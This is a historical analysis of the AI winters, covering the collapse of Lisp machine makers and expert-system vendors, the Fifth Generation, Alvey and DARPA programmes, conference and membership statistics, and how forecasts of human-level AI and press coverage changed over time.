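Symbolics employed more than 1,000 people at its peak. Around the end of 1986, it laid off 160 people, 17% of its workforce, after losing $18.1 million in one quarter. The trade news service Tech Monitor blamed AI software companies' sudden rush to rewrite their tools in C, a general-purpose programming language, so that the tools would run on ordinary computers. About a year later, Tech Monitor reported that Symbolics had about 730 staff and was cutting another 10%. Phillips writes that the company shrank to 450 people after a new chief executive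 took over in 1988.

Price was probably the main reason. In 1988 a Symbolics machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a Sun workstation that ran Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000 and could do other work too. Tom Knight, one of the original designers, told Phillips that the Symbolics machine was still much better but cost about twice as much. There were also few potential customers left. According to a 1988 industry newsletter, there were about 7,000 Lisp machines in the world and possibly fewer experienced Lisp programmers.

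Symbolics contributed to its own decline. It delivered some new models one or two years late, and in 1986 it signed ten-year leases on offices it did not end up needing. Customers who wanted only its software had to buy the computer as well. Many of its early buyers had money from "Star Wars", the American missile-defence programme. That programme continued until 1993, so its end cannot explain a fall in sales that began in 1987, although Graylin and colleagues link part of the fall to it. Smaller defence orders may have contributed.

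Other Lisp machine makers also went bankrupt or left the business. LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Texas Instruments lost money on industrial automation and AI that year, partly because a major customer had gone bankrupt. Tech Monitor guessed in *Texas Instruments 1987 net sales declined moderately* that the customer was LMI. Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp machine in 1991. Xerox moved its AI business into a new company in 1988 and closed it in 1989. Phillips dates Symbolics's bankruptcy to January 1993, though the company was still filing reports with the US financial regulator in 1996.

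Customers could stop buying Lisp machines without losing faith in AI. A laboratory could replace its Symbolics machine with a Sun and keep writing the same kind of program for less money. In *The Lisp Machine* (1991), Withington, a Symbolics engineer who still defended the machine, attributed its unpopularity to failed manufacturers, a move towards standard equipment and improvements in ordinary processors. The collapse of the Lisp-machine makers is therefore poor evidence that expert systems had stopped working.

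### Software companies after 1987

The software companies had more trouble with their products. The main one was a shell, a program that applied rules the buyer had to supply, and supplying them was the expensive part. According to Senator, customers wanted finished systems for their own line of business. Corporate computing departments also wanted software that worked with their mainframes and databases, but many early tools ran only in Lisp.

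*Expert systems* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988), an extract from a report by the London consultancy Ovum, called 1987–88 a "terrible period" for the business. All four leading American start-ups had made losses and cut staff, and most of the pioneering companies in Britain were losing money too. Ovum concluded that big companies generally would not pay $50,000 a copy for a tool that one person used. Tools costing around $100 had not found a mass market either.

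But the market was already moving to other products. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) estimated that American tool vendors earned $87.8 million in 1988 and $104.7 million in 1989, a rise of 19%. Sales of mainframe tools doubled from $11 million to $22 million, while sales of small tools for personal computers fell from $11 million to $6.5 million. The newsletter announced that the AI winter was over.

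The newsletter's figures are rough, and it said its method was not scientific. Its article puts 1989 sales of medium-sized tools at about $30 million, while its summary table gives $23.5 million. Ovum's estimates of the market were about twice as high. Both publishers also sold advice to people in the business, which gave them some reason to be optimistic. But both reported the failures, and they agreed that users were doing better than suppliers.

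Some investors were still willing to fund AI companies. AICorp, which sold one of the successful mainframe tools, raised $21.4 million by selling shares to the public in June 1990. In 1999, Phillips again looked up the companies she had studied. Only one of the 11 software companies had gone bankrupt and disappeared. The other ten survived in some form, several as parts of other businesses. Both Lisp-machine makers had gone bankrupt.

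She chose these companies herself, so the proportions may not hold for the whole industry. Even so, a company selling rules or consulting could adapt to new machines and markets much more easily than one with a factory full of Lisp machines.

### What became of the early expert systems

A supplier can fail while its customers keep using its systems, so the best test of the technology is what happened to the systems themselves. For *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* (1995), Grandon Gill used the telephone to find out what had happened to an important subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue over the five years after it was compiled. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or lost their owners' support, but about a third were still thriving.

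Gill found that so many systems were short-lived mainly because of management problems, not because they missed technical or economic targets. Users would not accept some systems, and some companies could not keep the developers or handle the change from building a system to maintaining it. In other cases, the organisation's priorities had shifted.

Gill's results rule out the simplest version of the story, in which companies bought expert systems, discovered that they didn't work and threw them away. He found more than a few healthy survivors, and bad answers and wasted money together didn't explain most of the losses.

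But his division between technical and managerial causes is less clear than it looks, because an expert system could meet its targets when finished and still be hard to maintain. DEC's recruits needed about three months to become proficient in XCON's programming language, and later they had to keep up with thousands of changed rules a year. If a smaller company lost its only trained developer, it would have had a staffing problem because this kind of program needed so much specialist attention.

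Gill's sample is also somewhat biased in the technology's favour, because a catalogue of commercial applications leaves out most of the prototypes that never reached a customer. Ovum complained in 1988 that too many projects still ended without a working system of any value. But ordinary business software also goes out of use when managers or priorities change, so without a comparison group of conventional programs from 1987, it is hard to say how bad a survival rate of one in three was.

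Surveys of published reports differ on how many expert systems were in use. Mingers and Adlam (1989) found few reports of working systems, while *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* later found records of 440 in use. Most of the difference may be due to timing, since 97% of the papers in the later survey had appeared since 1986. Ovum's research supports this explanation. In spring 1988 its staff contacted 29 banks that were leading users of the technology and found working systems in 19. They studied 12 of these banks more closely, and at least seven had put their systems into operation within the previous year.

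At Banque Hervet in France, a system that advised on small-business loans cut decision time from ten days to an hour and a half. A published report like this shows that a system once worked, but not that anyone was still using it five years later. Together, the surveys suggest that expert systems often did narrow jobs well, that more were coming into use while their suppliers were losing money, and that many owners had underestimated the cost of maintaining them.

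Rule processing remained in use after many of the systems built on it were gone. Oracle and other database companies built it into their products, where it became one feature among many. In 1989 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence started a separate annual conference for applications, which accepted only systems that had been put to use.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and Britain's Alvey programme

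Governments had entered the field largely because of Japan. Phillips traces Japan's Fifth Generation project to a planning meeting in 1979. The project brought together government, universities and industry to make AI a reality by 1992, and it included work on computers that people could use in ordinary language. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had led much of the early work on expert systems, co-wrote a book warning that Japan might overtake the United States. He called for a national programme in response. He had also co-founded two of the leading American expert-system companies, so he stood to gain from such a programme.

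The results did not justify the alarm. The project cost $400 million and missed many of its goals, and Phillips summarises several explanations from later books. J. Marshall Unger argued in 1987 that the real motive for the project was that Western-designed computers handled the Japanese writing system badly. Others blamed excessive expectations, the difficulty of setting up a new kind of laboratory in Japan, and researchers who weren't very enthusiastic.

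Japan's government funded the Fifth Generation project for the planned ten years, even after it ran into trouble, and the project's research institute stayed open until 1995 for a smaller follow-up. Although the technology fell short of its promises, the project is a poor example of funders withdrawing support in response.

Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which started in 1983 and cost about £350 million over five years, including about £200 million of public money. It funded work on knowledge-based systems, chips, software engineering and speech technology, and tried to teach British companies what the technology could do. AI was only one part of the programme, so the total is a poor guide to how much went to AI research.

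D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins updated a survey of British business applications that they had prepared for the Alvey Directorate, the office that ran the programme. They found that the systems in use were relatively simple. They thought this simplicity might help correct managers' misconceptions about the technology, but they wanted companies to move on to more significant applications. They also agreed with Ovum that expensive American workstations and software had made very little impact on British business, where cheap British shells for personal computers dominated.

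Phillips notes that British researchers founded fewer companies than American researchers did, which she attributes to Britain's business climate. Alvey ended in the late 1980s without a national successor of the same size. British groups could still apply to ESPRIT, the European research programme that had started at about the same time as Alvey.

### DARPA's Strategic Computing

DARPA promoted its Strategic Computing Initiative to Congress as a source of direct military applications. According to Communications of the ACM, the plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would work on a much larger scale once computers improved. The programme therefore also paid for microelectronics and massively parallel supercomputers, which use many processors at once. Its autonomous vehicle was one test of whether all these parts would work together.

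According to Roland and Shiman's history, extra spending on computer research totaled $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, about what DARPA had planned. However, the purpose of that spending changed greatly. DARPA dropped the vehicle despite its successful demonstration. In a passage that Communications of the ACM quotes, Roland and Shiman write that the agency's leaders chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turn to high-performance computing.

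Disappointing results partly explain the decision. Most of the AI work had gone less well than speech recognition, and the vehicle was still far from anything the Army could use. But federal budgets were also tight, and new managers at DARPA had different interests. DARPA had made a similar decision about the Harpy speech system in the 1970s. In both cases, researchers passed the test they were given but didn't produce something their sponsor wanted to buy.

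Thinking Machines, which made parallel supercomputers, filed for bankruptcy in 1994 despite heavy backing from DARPA. Some AI work lasted longer. Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge for computers, started at a consortium that American companies had set up in response to Japan. When the consortium began to break up in 1994, the project moved to a company of its own. Carnegie Mellon's Navlab group, which had received money from DARPA's vehicle programme, kept building self-driving vehicles after the agency had abandoned its own.

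## What counts of people, papers and money show

Counts of members, conference registrations and book mentions suggest that AI grew throughout the 1970s, so the field as a whole had no first winter. Cuts at a few rich laboratories would barely show up in these counts, so they may still have happened. The counts fell in the second winter, but by very different amounts. The trade exhibition at the main American conference lost almost all its profit, while the society that ran it lost a much smaller share of its members.

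### Haigh's case against a first winter

In Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh relies mainly on membership figures for SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, near the end of what most accounts treat as the worst years, it had about 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so AI was becoming a larger part of computing, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

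Other signs also suggest that the field grew during the 1970s. *Conferences, Books, and Funding* (Nilsson, 2013) dates the first large conference devoted entirely to AI to May 1969. In 1977, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) had nearly 1,000 registrants. Haigh found seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. In 1979, researchers founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

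Haigh also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which plots how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980, while "cybernetics" and "automata" declined sharply.

The book counts are the weaker evidence. They stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, when ARPA was funding AI research generously, so a rise in mentions doesn't rule out a shortage of money. Books attacking AI also add to the count, and critics of the field published several in this period.

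The membership figures are better, but some of the growth may have come from the expansion of computing courses. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, a sixfold rise, according to Communications of the ACM. SIGART's membership grew five- to sixfold from 1969 to 1978. Many of the new members may have been young programmers who were curious about AI but did no research in it. Even so, they probably would not have joined in such numbers if AI had lost its reputation.

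### Interest in AI and money for AI

The best reply to Haigh is that SIGART membership measures interest, while the supposed cuts fell on a few well-funded laboratories. Suppose three laboratories with 100 researchers each lost a third of them. The field would have lost 100 of its best-equipped people. But SIGART gained about 2,260 members between 1973 and 1978, so its membership would have risen steeply even if all 100 had left SIGART.

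Haigh accepts much of this. He quotes a description in SIGART's bulletin that divided American AI into a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and scattered people in other subjects who thought AI might be useful to them. He acknowledges that people at the visible sites may have suffered while general interest in AI grew.

Those sites also had influence out of proportion to their numbers. At the 1977 conference, at least six of the nine invited papers came from Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy, or Herbert Simon and his intellectual descendants. Simon, at Carnegie Mellon, was one of the field's founders. A funding cut to these researchers' laboratories alone could have changed what the whole field worked on.

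It is much less clear that AI funding fell. According to the National Research Council, ARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not stop "or even diminish much" after 1969, though the agency asked for more interim reports and more tangible results. ARPA's speech programme also added $3 million a year from 1971. Project MAC, the agency's big computing project at MIT, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, so the speech programme's budget was about four times that amount.

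Although Nils Nilsson worked at SRI, another of the favoured laboratories, the summary of his chapter on the period says only that support for basic research "grew and then waned a bit". Singularity Weblog's *AI is So Hot, We've Forgotten All About the AI Winter*, which draws on his recollections, puts the stall in the late 1970s and suggests it was "more of a light freeze than a permafrost". The timing is plausible because the speech programme ended in 1976, and unless DARPA moved the money to other AI projects, the laboratories lost $3 million a year.

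Inflation may explain some of the disagreement. American consumer prices rose by about two-thirds between 1974 and 1980, so a laboratory whose grant stayed the same in dollars would have lost about 40% of its buying power. Its director could truthfully remember lean years even though the agency's budget tables show no cut.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to add up DARPA's payments to each major laboratory for every year from the late 1960s to the early 1980s, adjust them for inflation, and compare them with the number of staff and doctoral students. If the payments fell by half and stayed there, the insiders would be right about their laboratories, though Haigh would still be right about the field. If the payments merely stopped growing, "winter" would be the wrong word even for MIT and Stanford. Researchers could use the SRC's grant records to answer the same question for Edinburgh.

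Counts of new doctorates would also help, because they show whether laboratories could still support students. But the figures in circulation are too recent to cover the 1970s. For example, Klein reports in *2019 AI report tracks profound growth* that more than 21% of new computer science PhDs in North America in 2018 had specialised in AI or machine learning.

For now, Haigh has the better case. The membership figures he uses nearly triple during the years when the field was supposedly in retreat. The evidence on the other side is personal memories, one well-documented funding cut in Britain and a change in the terms of American grants. This shows that some researchers had a bad decade, but not that funding and confidence fell sharply across the field.

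### Who stopped coming to the conferences

Haigh's figures in Communications of the ACM are evidence of a second AI winter. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

AAAI's records show that its membership doubled from 3,000 to 6,100 during the boom year of 1984, then rose another 15% in the first quarter of 1985, from 7,492 to 8,651. IJCAI's organisers planned to cap attendance at 5,000 that year. If they turned people away, the attendance figures understate demand near the peak.

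Attendance at AAAI's conference, the main American meeting, showed no sign of a slump by the summer of 1988, two years after the overall peak. Symbolics had already lost almost half its product sales by then. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* puts attendance in 1986 at about 5,100. For 1988, AAAI reported 5,588 paid attendees, not counting 1,731 exhibitors' staff and 185 journalists, though the number of exhibitors had fallen from 110 to 96. The two attendance totals may not cover the same groups, and Haigh's combined series includes other conferences, so 1986 could still be the right date for the overall peak.

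Most people at these meetings were not academics. In 1988, 14% of attendees were research scientists and 8% were professors, deans or teachers. Managers (13%) and engineers were each about as numerous as research scientists. A fall in attendance after the boom could therefore mean that companies had stopped sending staff to look at products, even if every researcher still came.

The association's accounts support this reading. Its main sources of profit changed as follows between 1987 and 1992:

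- **Exhibits:** from $380,086 to $11,093, a fall of 97%.
- **Tutorials:** from $594,434 to $87,283, a fall of 85%.
- **Memberships:** from $319,208 to $306,285, a fall of 4%.

AAAI (1993) recorded in the minutes of a March 1993 meeting that exhibit revenue had "plummeted" because the industry had turned to other things, and that attendance at the spring research symposium was down only "somewhat".

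AAAI's income from membership fees makes its membership look healthier than it was, because the association had raised its basic fee from $25 to $40. Membership had reached about 13,000 by the winter of 1990, according to AAAI, and the 1993 minutes record a two-year decline but no total. The accounts show $446,031 in membership fees for 1992, equivalent to roughly 11,000 people paying $40 each. Students paid half price and foreign members paid $25 extra, so the true number could easily be a thousand or two higher or lower. On that estimate, AAAI had lost perhaps 15% of its members by 1992 but was still bigger than in early 1985.

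Boom-time profits also protected AAAI. Buchanan (2005) recalls in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* that the expert-systems boom brought in substantial income and that he helped find professional managers to invest it. The association's reserves grew from $4.4 million at the end of 1987 to $7.0 million at the end of 1992. In 1988 its council decided to spend the interest on scholarships, workshops and similar projects, and in 1992 the association still gave out about $200,000 in grants and scholarships. Some of the money that paid for students to attend conferences in the 1990s came from what companies had spent on exhibition stands in the 1980s.

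The 1999 low point is harder to interpret because the field was splitting up. Two general conferences dominated in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s researchers had spread across about a dozen. Senator gives the example of a data-mining conference that AAAI sponsored from 1995 and that became independent in 1999. If the combined total leaves out some of the new meetings, researchers who only changed conferences would look as if they had left the field.

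Attendance then grew quickly. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* counts 27,396 attendees at six of the largest conferences in 2018, after average growth of 21% a year from 2011. That growth rate implies about 7,200 attendees in 2011. Naylor, a publisher for professional associations, reports that AAAI's 2026 meeting in Singapore drew 10,000 people.

Comparisons with the 1980s need some care. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) warns that recent totals include people who took part online. Companies also have a large presence at conferences again. *Is there a future for large AI conferences?* (2026), an essay by a member of AAAI's executive council, describes the biggest machine-learning conferences as having largely turned into job fairs, where technology companies recruit and give lavish parties. If those companies stopped hiring,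 attendance could drop steeply again without much change in the amount of research.

### Books, prizes and South Korea

The longest decline is in book mentions. "Artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" were equally common in books at the end of the 1980s, and use of both terms then fell steeply. By 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak, and its use was still falling, according to Communications of the ACM. Partly on this basis, Haigh says the winter lasted two decades.

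But these counts only measure how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears. Many people who worked on neural networks or speech recognition in those years called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition, so the phrase could become rarer while the work expanded. Books also take years to write, which delays both the fall and the recovery in the counts.

Haigh's other sign of a long winter is the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Nobody from AI won it between 1995 and 2010, a gap of sixteen years. This is weak evidence of a winter, because an earlier gap lasted eighteen years and included the whole expert-systems boom. AI researchers made up four of the first ten winners, the last two in 1975, but nobody from AI won again until 1994.

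The awards also come long after the work. Judea Pearl, whose 2011 award ended the second gap, won for methods of reasoning with probabilities that he had set out in a 1988 book. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 award for research on neural networks that they had largely done while AI was out of fashion. A gap in the prize list shows what senior computer scientists admired at the time, but it is a bad guide to whether anyone was doing important work.

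South Korean AI research kept growing through the expert-systems bust. Haigh cites an article by Shin that calls this a "spring" in its title, but Haigh gives no figures. A field that starts with very few researchers in one country can grow there for years while the world total shrinks. The Korean case is still evidence against the idea that the faults of expert systems were enough by themselves to stop AI research wherever people learned about them.

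### Papers, and the words in their titles

Of these counts, the number of papers is the closest measure of research itself, and it gives little support to the idea of a winter that lasted two decades. AI Index (2017), from a Stanford project that tracks the field, counted computer science papers tagged "artificial intelligence" in Scopus, a large database of academic publications. The annual number had grown more than ninefold since 1996, compared with sixfold for computer science as a whole, so AI's share had risen by about half. Some of the increase came from the boom after 2012, but the report also found that publishing and student enrolment grew steadily from 2000, while investors only became interested around 2010.

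This series starts in 1996, too late to show whether the number of papers fell when the expert-systems market collapsed. The counts also depend on how the database applied the tag, and a weak paper counts as much as an important one.

Senator counted nine papers at the 1982 AAAI conference with "expert" or "expert system" in their titles. But title counts miss most papers about applications. He found 23 that year, and only four had "expert" in the title.

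From 1989 he could also follow the association's separate conference for working systems, Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence (IAAI). The word "expert" appeared in 6 of its 30 titles in 1989, 7 of 22 in 1990 and 8 of 21 in 1991. From 1992 to 1996 the yearly counts were 1 of 19, 5 of 16, 5 of 16, 1 of 17 and 4 of 18. These numbers are small, so it makes more sense to group them. The word appeared in 29% of titles in the first three years and 19% in the next five.

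During the same period, according to Senator, expert systems disappeared from the titles at the main AAAI conference. So researchers stopped presenting them as a research topic while other people were still building, using and reporting on them. The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use and that the North American market was worth roughly $250 million a year.

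Senator also counted AAAI paper titles that mention large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. He found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. He concludes that research interest in them now far exceeds interest in expert systems at their height. In absolute numbers it clearly does, but the conference is also much larger than it was in the 1980s, and he doesn't give the total number of papers.

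His figures for IAAI allow a fairer comparison. Language models appeared in the titles of 4 of the 9 papers on deployed applications in 2025, or 44%, compared with 38% for "expert" in 1991. If one fewer title had mentioned them, the 2025 figure would have been 33%. So language models were about as dominant among systems in use in 2025 as expert systems had been at their peak.

### Federal money and the order of the decline

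American government funding for AI fell later than the market did. Federal spending on AI research more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, when the Lisp-machine makers were already failing. The clearest fall is in DARPA's information sciences budget, which dropped by 37% between 1991 and 1996. These figures don't form a continuous series, since the first covers all federal AI research and the second covers one budget line at one agency. Federal totals also don't show who got the money, so they could rise while a famous laboratory lost a grant.

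The table puts the main series together. A dash means that the figures don't cover that stage.

| Measure | Start | Peak | Trough | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGART membership | 1,241 (1973) | Still rising at 3,500 (1978) | None in the 1970s | – |
| "Artificial intelligence" in books | Rising from 1970 | 1980s | Under a third of peak by 2010, still falling | After 2010 |
| Combined conference attendance | – | 1986 | About 1999 | Early 2010s |
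| AAAI membership | 3,000 (1984) | About 13,000 (1990) | Falling by 1993 | – |
| AAAI exhibit profits | – | $380,086 (1987) | $11,093 (1992) | – |
| Turing Awards for AI | Four of the first ten winners | – | None 1976–93 or 1995–2010 | 2011 |
| AI papers per year | 1996 | Still rising in 2017 | None since 1996 | – |
| "Expert" in IAAI titles | 6 of 30 (1989) | 8 of 21 (1991) | 1 of 19 (1992) | 5 of 16 (1993) |
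| Federal AI research funding | $106 million (1984) | $274 million (1988) | – | – |
| DARPA information sciences | – | $35 million (1991) | $22 million (1996) | – |
| South Korean papers and funding | Late 1980s | Still rising in the early 1990s | None reported | – |

Some of the peaks and troughs are just the first or last year for which a figure exists, but the order of the declines is still informative. Hardware sales fell first, from 1986. AAAI's membership was growing or steady around 1990 and declined over the next two years, and DARPA's basic research budget shrank after that. These dates are consistent with Roger Schank's 1984 prediction that disappointed companies would turn the Defense Department against AI, if the effect took about five years. But the Cold War also ended in that period and Congress was cutting the whole defence budget, which would explain the dates equally well.

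## How expectations changed: forecasts, press coverage and names

Dated forecasts and newspaper articles show what the people who wrote them believed AI would be able to do, which money and membership figures don't. They suggest that researchers mostly stopped predicting human-level machines in public after the early 1970s, and that the press lost interest in AI after 1987. Some researchers moved their predicted dates later, but there is little evidence that anyone got better at predicting.

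### Forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s

Herbert Simon made the most famous forecasts. In a 1957 talk, he said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and write music that critics admired. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do".

Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and read many of them in context. He doubts that Simon's 1960 sentence was about human-level AI, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. This defence is only partly convincing, because comparative advantage depends on relative skill, so people can have it even when machines are better at everything. If a machine does bookkeeping 50 times as fast as a person but drives a digger only twice as fast,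 it makes sense for the machine to do the bookkeeping while the person drives the digger. Simon was moderate about what would happen to jobs, but his technical forecast was as bold as it sounds and proved wrong.

Later writers have made Simon's forecast even bolder. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, says he predicted general-purpose superhuman intelligence within a decade, but he gave two decades and claimed less. Another famous forecast may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky had predicted in print in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

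The British mathematician I. J. Good is a more useful case because he gave several dates. In 1962 he guessed that in 1978 machines would start designing better machines and set off an explosion of scientific progress. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years his forecast moved 16 years later, a real change of belief that came before the usual dates for the first winter.

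Other scientists had never been so hopeful. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy told John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contained no forecast of when human-level machines would arrive. Optimists probably had more reason to publish a date, so collections of published forecasts may make the field look more confident than it was.

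### Michie's 1972 poll

The earliest known poll of the field, which Michie reported in *Nature* in 1973, is consistent with this. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated when computers would reach the level of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

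Michie described the method so briefly that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. The respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, and AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* suggests that people who expected a wait of 35 years may have rounded it up to 50.

Even so, most of these researchers were far more cautious than the scientists who told Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s. They answered before the SRC published his report, so the public row over it can't have made them cautious. Their median answer of 50 years pointed to 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. It's debatable whether that forecast was right, but it doesn't look wildly optimistic.

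Muehlhauser knows of no other survey that asked experts the question until 2005. That 33-year gap covers both winters, so no known survey shows how the field's opinion changed during either.

Public statements may also be a poor guide to what researchers privately thought. In June 1972 ten men, including Michie, met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the threats machine intelligence might pose to humanity. They concluded it was too early to speculate about how machine intelligence would affect society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a historical study of the meeting, calls this claim disingenuous and argues that it was partly motivated by threats to research funding. If that is right, some researchers had begun to keep quiet about powerful machines while still taking them seriously.

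### Fewer forecasts after 1973

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the next few decades. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined includes only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. For all three, they calculated when computers would match the estimated computing power of a human brain.

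Some of this silence reflected a real loss of confidence. Danny Hillis, who first visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974, remembered it growing explosively. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger tasks.

McCarthy said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years. That may have been an honest answer, but a forecast of somewhere between 1982 and 2477 is almost impossible to get wrong. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that long-range forecasts in many fields are too imprecise to judge. Forecasters who become vaguer after a failure will be wrong less often, even if they know no more about the future than before.

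According to Communications of the ACM, textbook authors also lowered their aims, giving up the dream of human-like machines once the early predictions had become embarrassing. In his 1977 textbook, Patrick Winston described the field's goals as making computers more useful and understanding the principles behind intelligence.

During the 1980s boom, companies expected expert systems to make money in narrow jobs, and few researchers were promising human-level machines. Winston told *Fortune* in 1982 that he feared a fad would create "romantic expectations" and end in disappointment again. The market's collapse a few years later discredited the companies' forecast, but it gave researchers much less reason to change their minds about human-level AI, because hardly any of them had predicted it for the 1980s or 1990s.

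But some researchers were gloomy about the field itself. According to Communications of the ACM, David Brée, the professor in charge of AI at the University of Manchester, described it in 1994 as mostly "thrashing around", with perhaps three islands of success. Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more".

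### Whether the dates improved

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to measure how good the forecasts were. They used 257 predictions published since 1950 and collected by the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with advanced AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year, using the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range and the median if several experts had answered. Some people had given a date only for a machine slightly below or above human level, and he used those dates unchanged.

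The experts' forecasts often differed by 50 years. The most common forecast was that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away. This range included 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen forecasts, most of them made before the second winter, had already failed, and they showed much the same pattern. If people in every decade say "about twenty years", the expected date moves a year later every year, and forecasters have learned nothing from the delay.

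However, the comparison with failed forecasts is weaker than it looks, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had already passed. A 1965 prediction that AI would take 60 years could not be among the failures, so the failed forecasts can't show how far ahead early forecasters usually looked.

Taking the median also hides disagreement. Armstrong's rule would reduce Michie's poll to a single forecast of about 50 years, leaving out the 42% who expected a longer wait. A reader raised a similar objection in a comment on *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post that used the same method.

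The collection is also lopsided. Of the 65 individual forecasts Muehlhauser sorted from a version of it, 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who had met in the 1990s, many on internet mailing lists. Another 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and only five came from the earliest AI scientists.

AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* concludes that forecasts look fairly similar over time, apart from a handful of very early, somewhat optimistic ones. That counts against the idea that forecasters learned much from the winters. But besides Michie's poll, AI Impacts counts only eleven predictions from before 1980 in its collection, too few to detect a moderate shift after the Lighthill report.

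### The *New York Times* from 1986

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) collected every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million in all. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to rate each one on five-point scales for relevance to AI and optimism about its future. The workers also marked specific hopes and concerns, such as better healthcare or lost jobs. An article counted as optimistic if its average optimism rating was above the midpoint.

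The newspaper wrote less about AI during the second winter, but its coverage did not turn pessimistic. The share of its articles that discussed AI fell from about 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, about three years before the breakthrough in computer vision. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

This rating is a poor guide to what reporters thought AI could do, though. An article warning about killer robots would count as pessimistic even if its author expected the robots to work very well. One of the concerns, "lack of progress", is a better measure of disappointment. The share of AI articles that mentioned it peaked in 1988, seven years before coverage reached its low. That year, the newspaper described an industry going through a "retrenchment" after failing to build machines that could recognise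 objects or reason like people. Many of the recent articles that raised this concern were discussing earlier disappointments.

The labels are rough because one worker's tick was enough to attach a concern to a paragraph. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two ticks removed the errors but missed 41% of the paragraphs that should have had the label.

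These data contain almost no information about the first winter. For 1956 to 1986, the researchers could search only short summaries of articles. Just 40 of those summaries mentioned AI, the first in 1977. If such sparse coverage was typical of the press, the general public had little confidence in AI to lose in 1974.

### New names for old work

Like the book counts, a newspaper search for "artificial intelligence" misses similar work done under other names. According to Communications of the ACM, promoters in the 1980s often used "expert systems" as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence". After the bust, "expert systems" fell out of use even faster than the older term. Encoded rules were used in the "business logic" of the 1990s and also became central to network security.

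People can change a label like this without changing their beliefs. A bank that screened loans with the same 200 rules in 1988 and 1995 still believed that rules could screen loans, whatever it called the program. Good, by contrast, kept writing about ultraintelligent machines but changed the date he predicted for them.

"Machine learning" is a harder case. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek has shown that many researchers already described their work as machine learning or pattern recognition in the 1950s and 1960s, so people who used those names in the 1990s weren't necessarily avoiding "AI" because it was discredited. IBM's speech-recognition group also did not think of its work as AI in the 1970s, although ARPA was funding speech recognition as part of AI.

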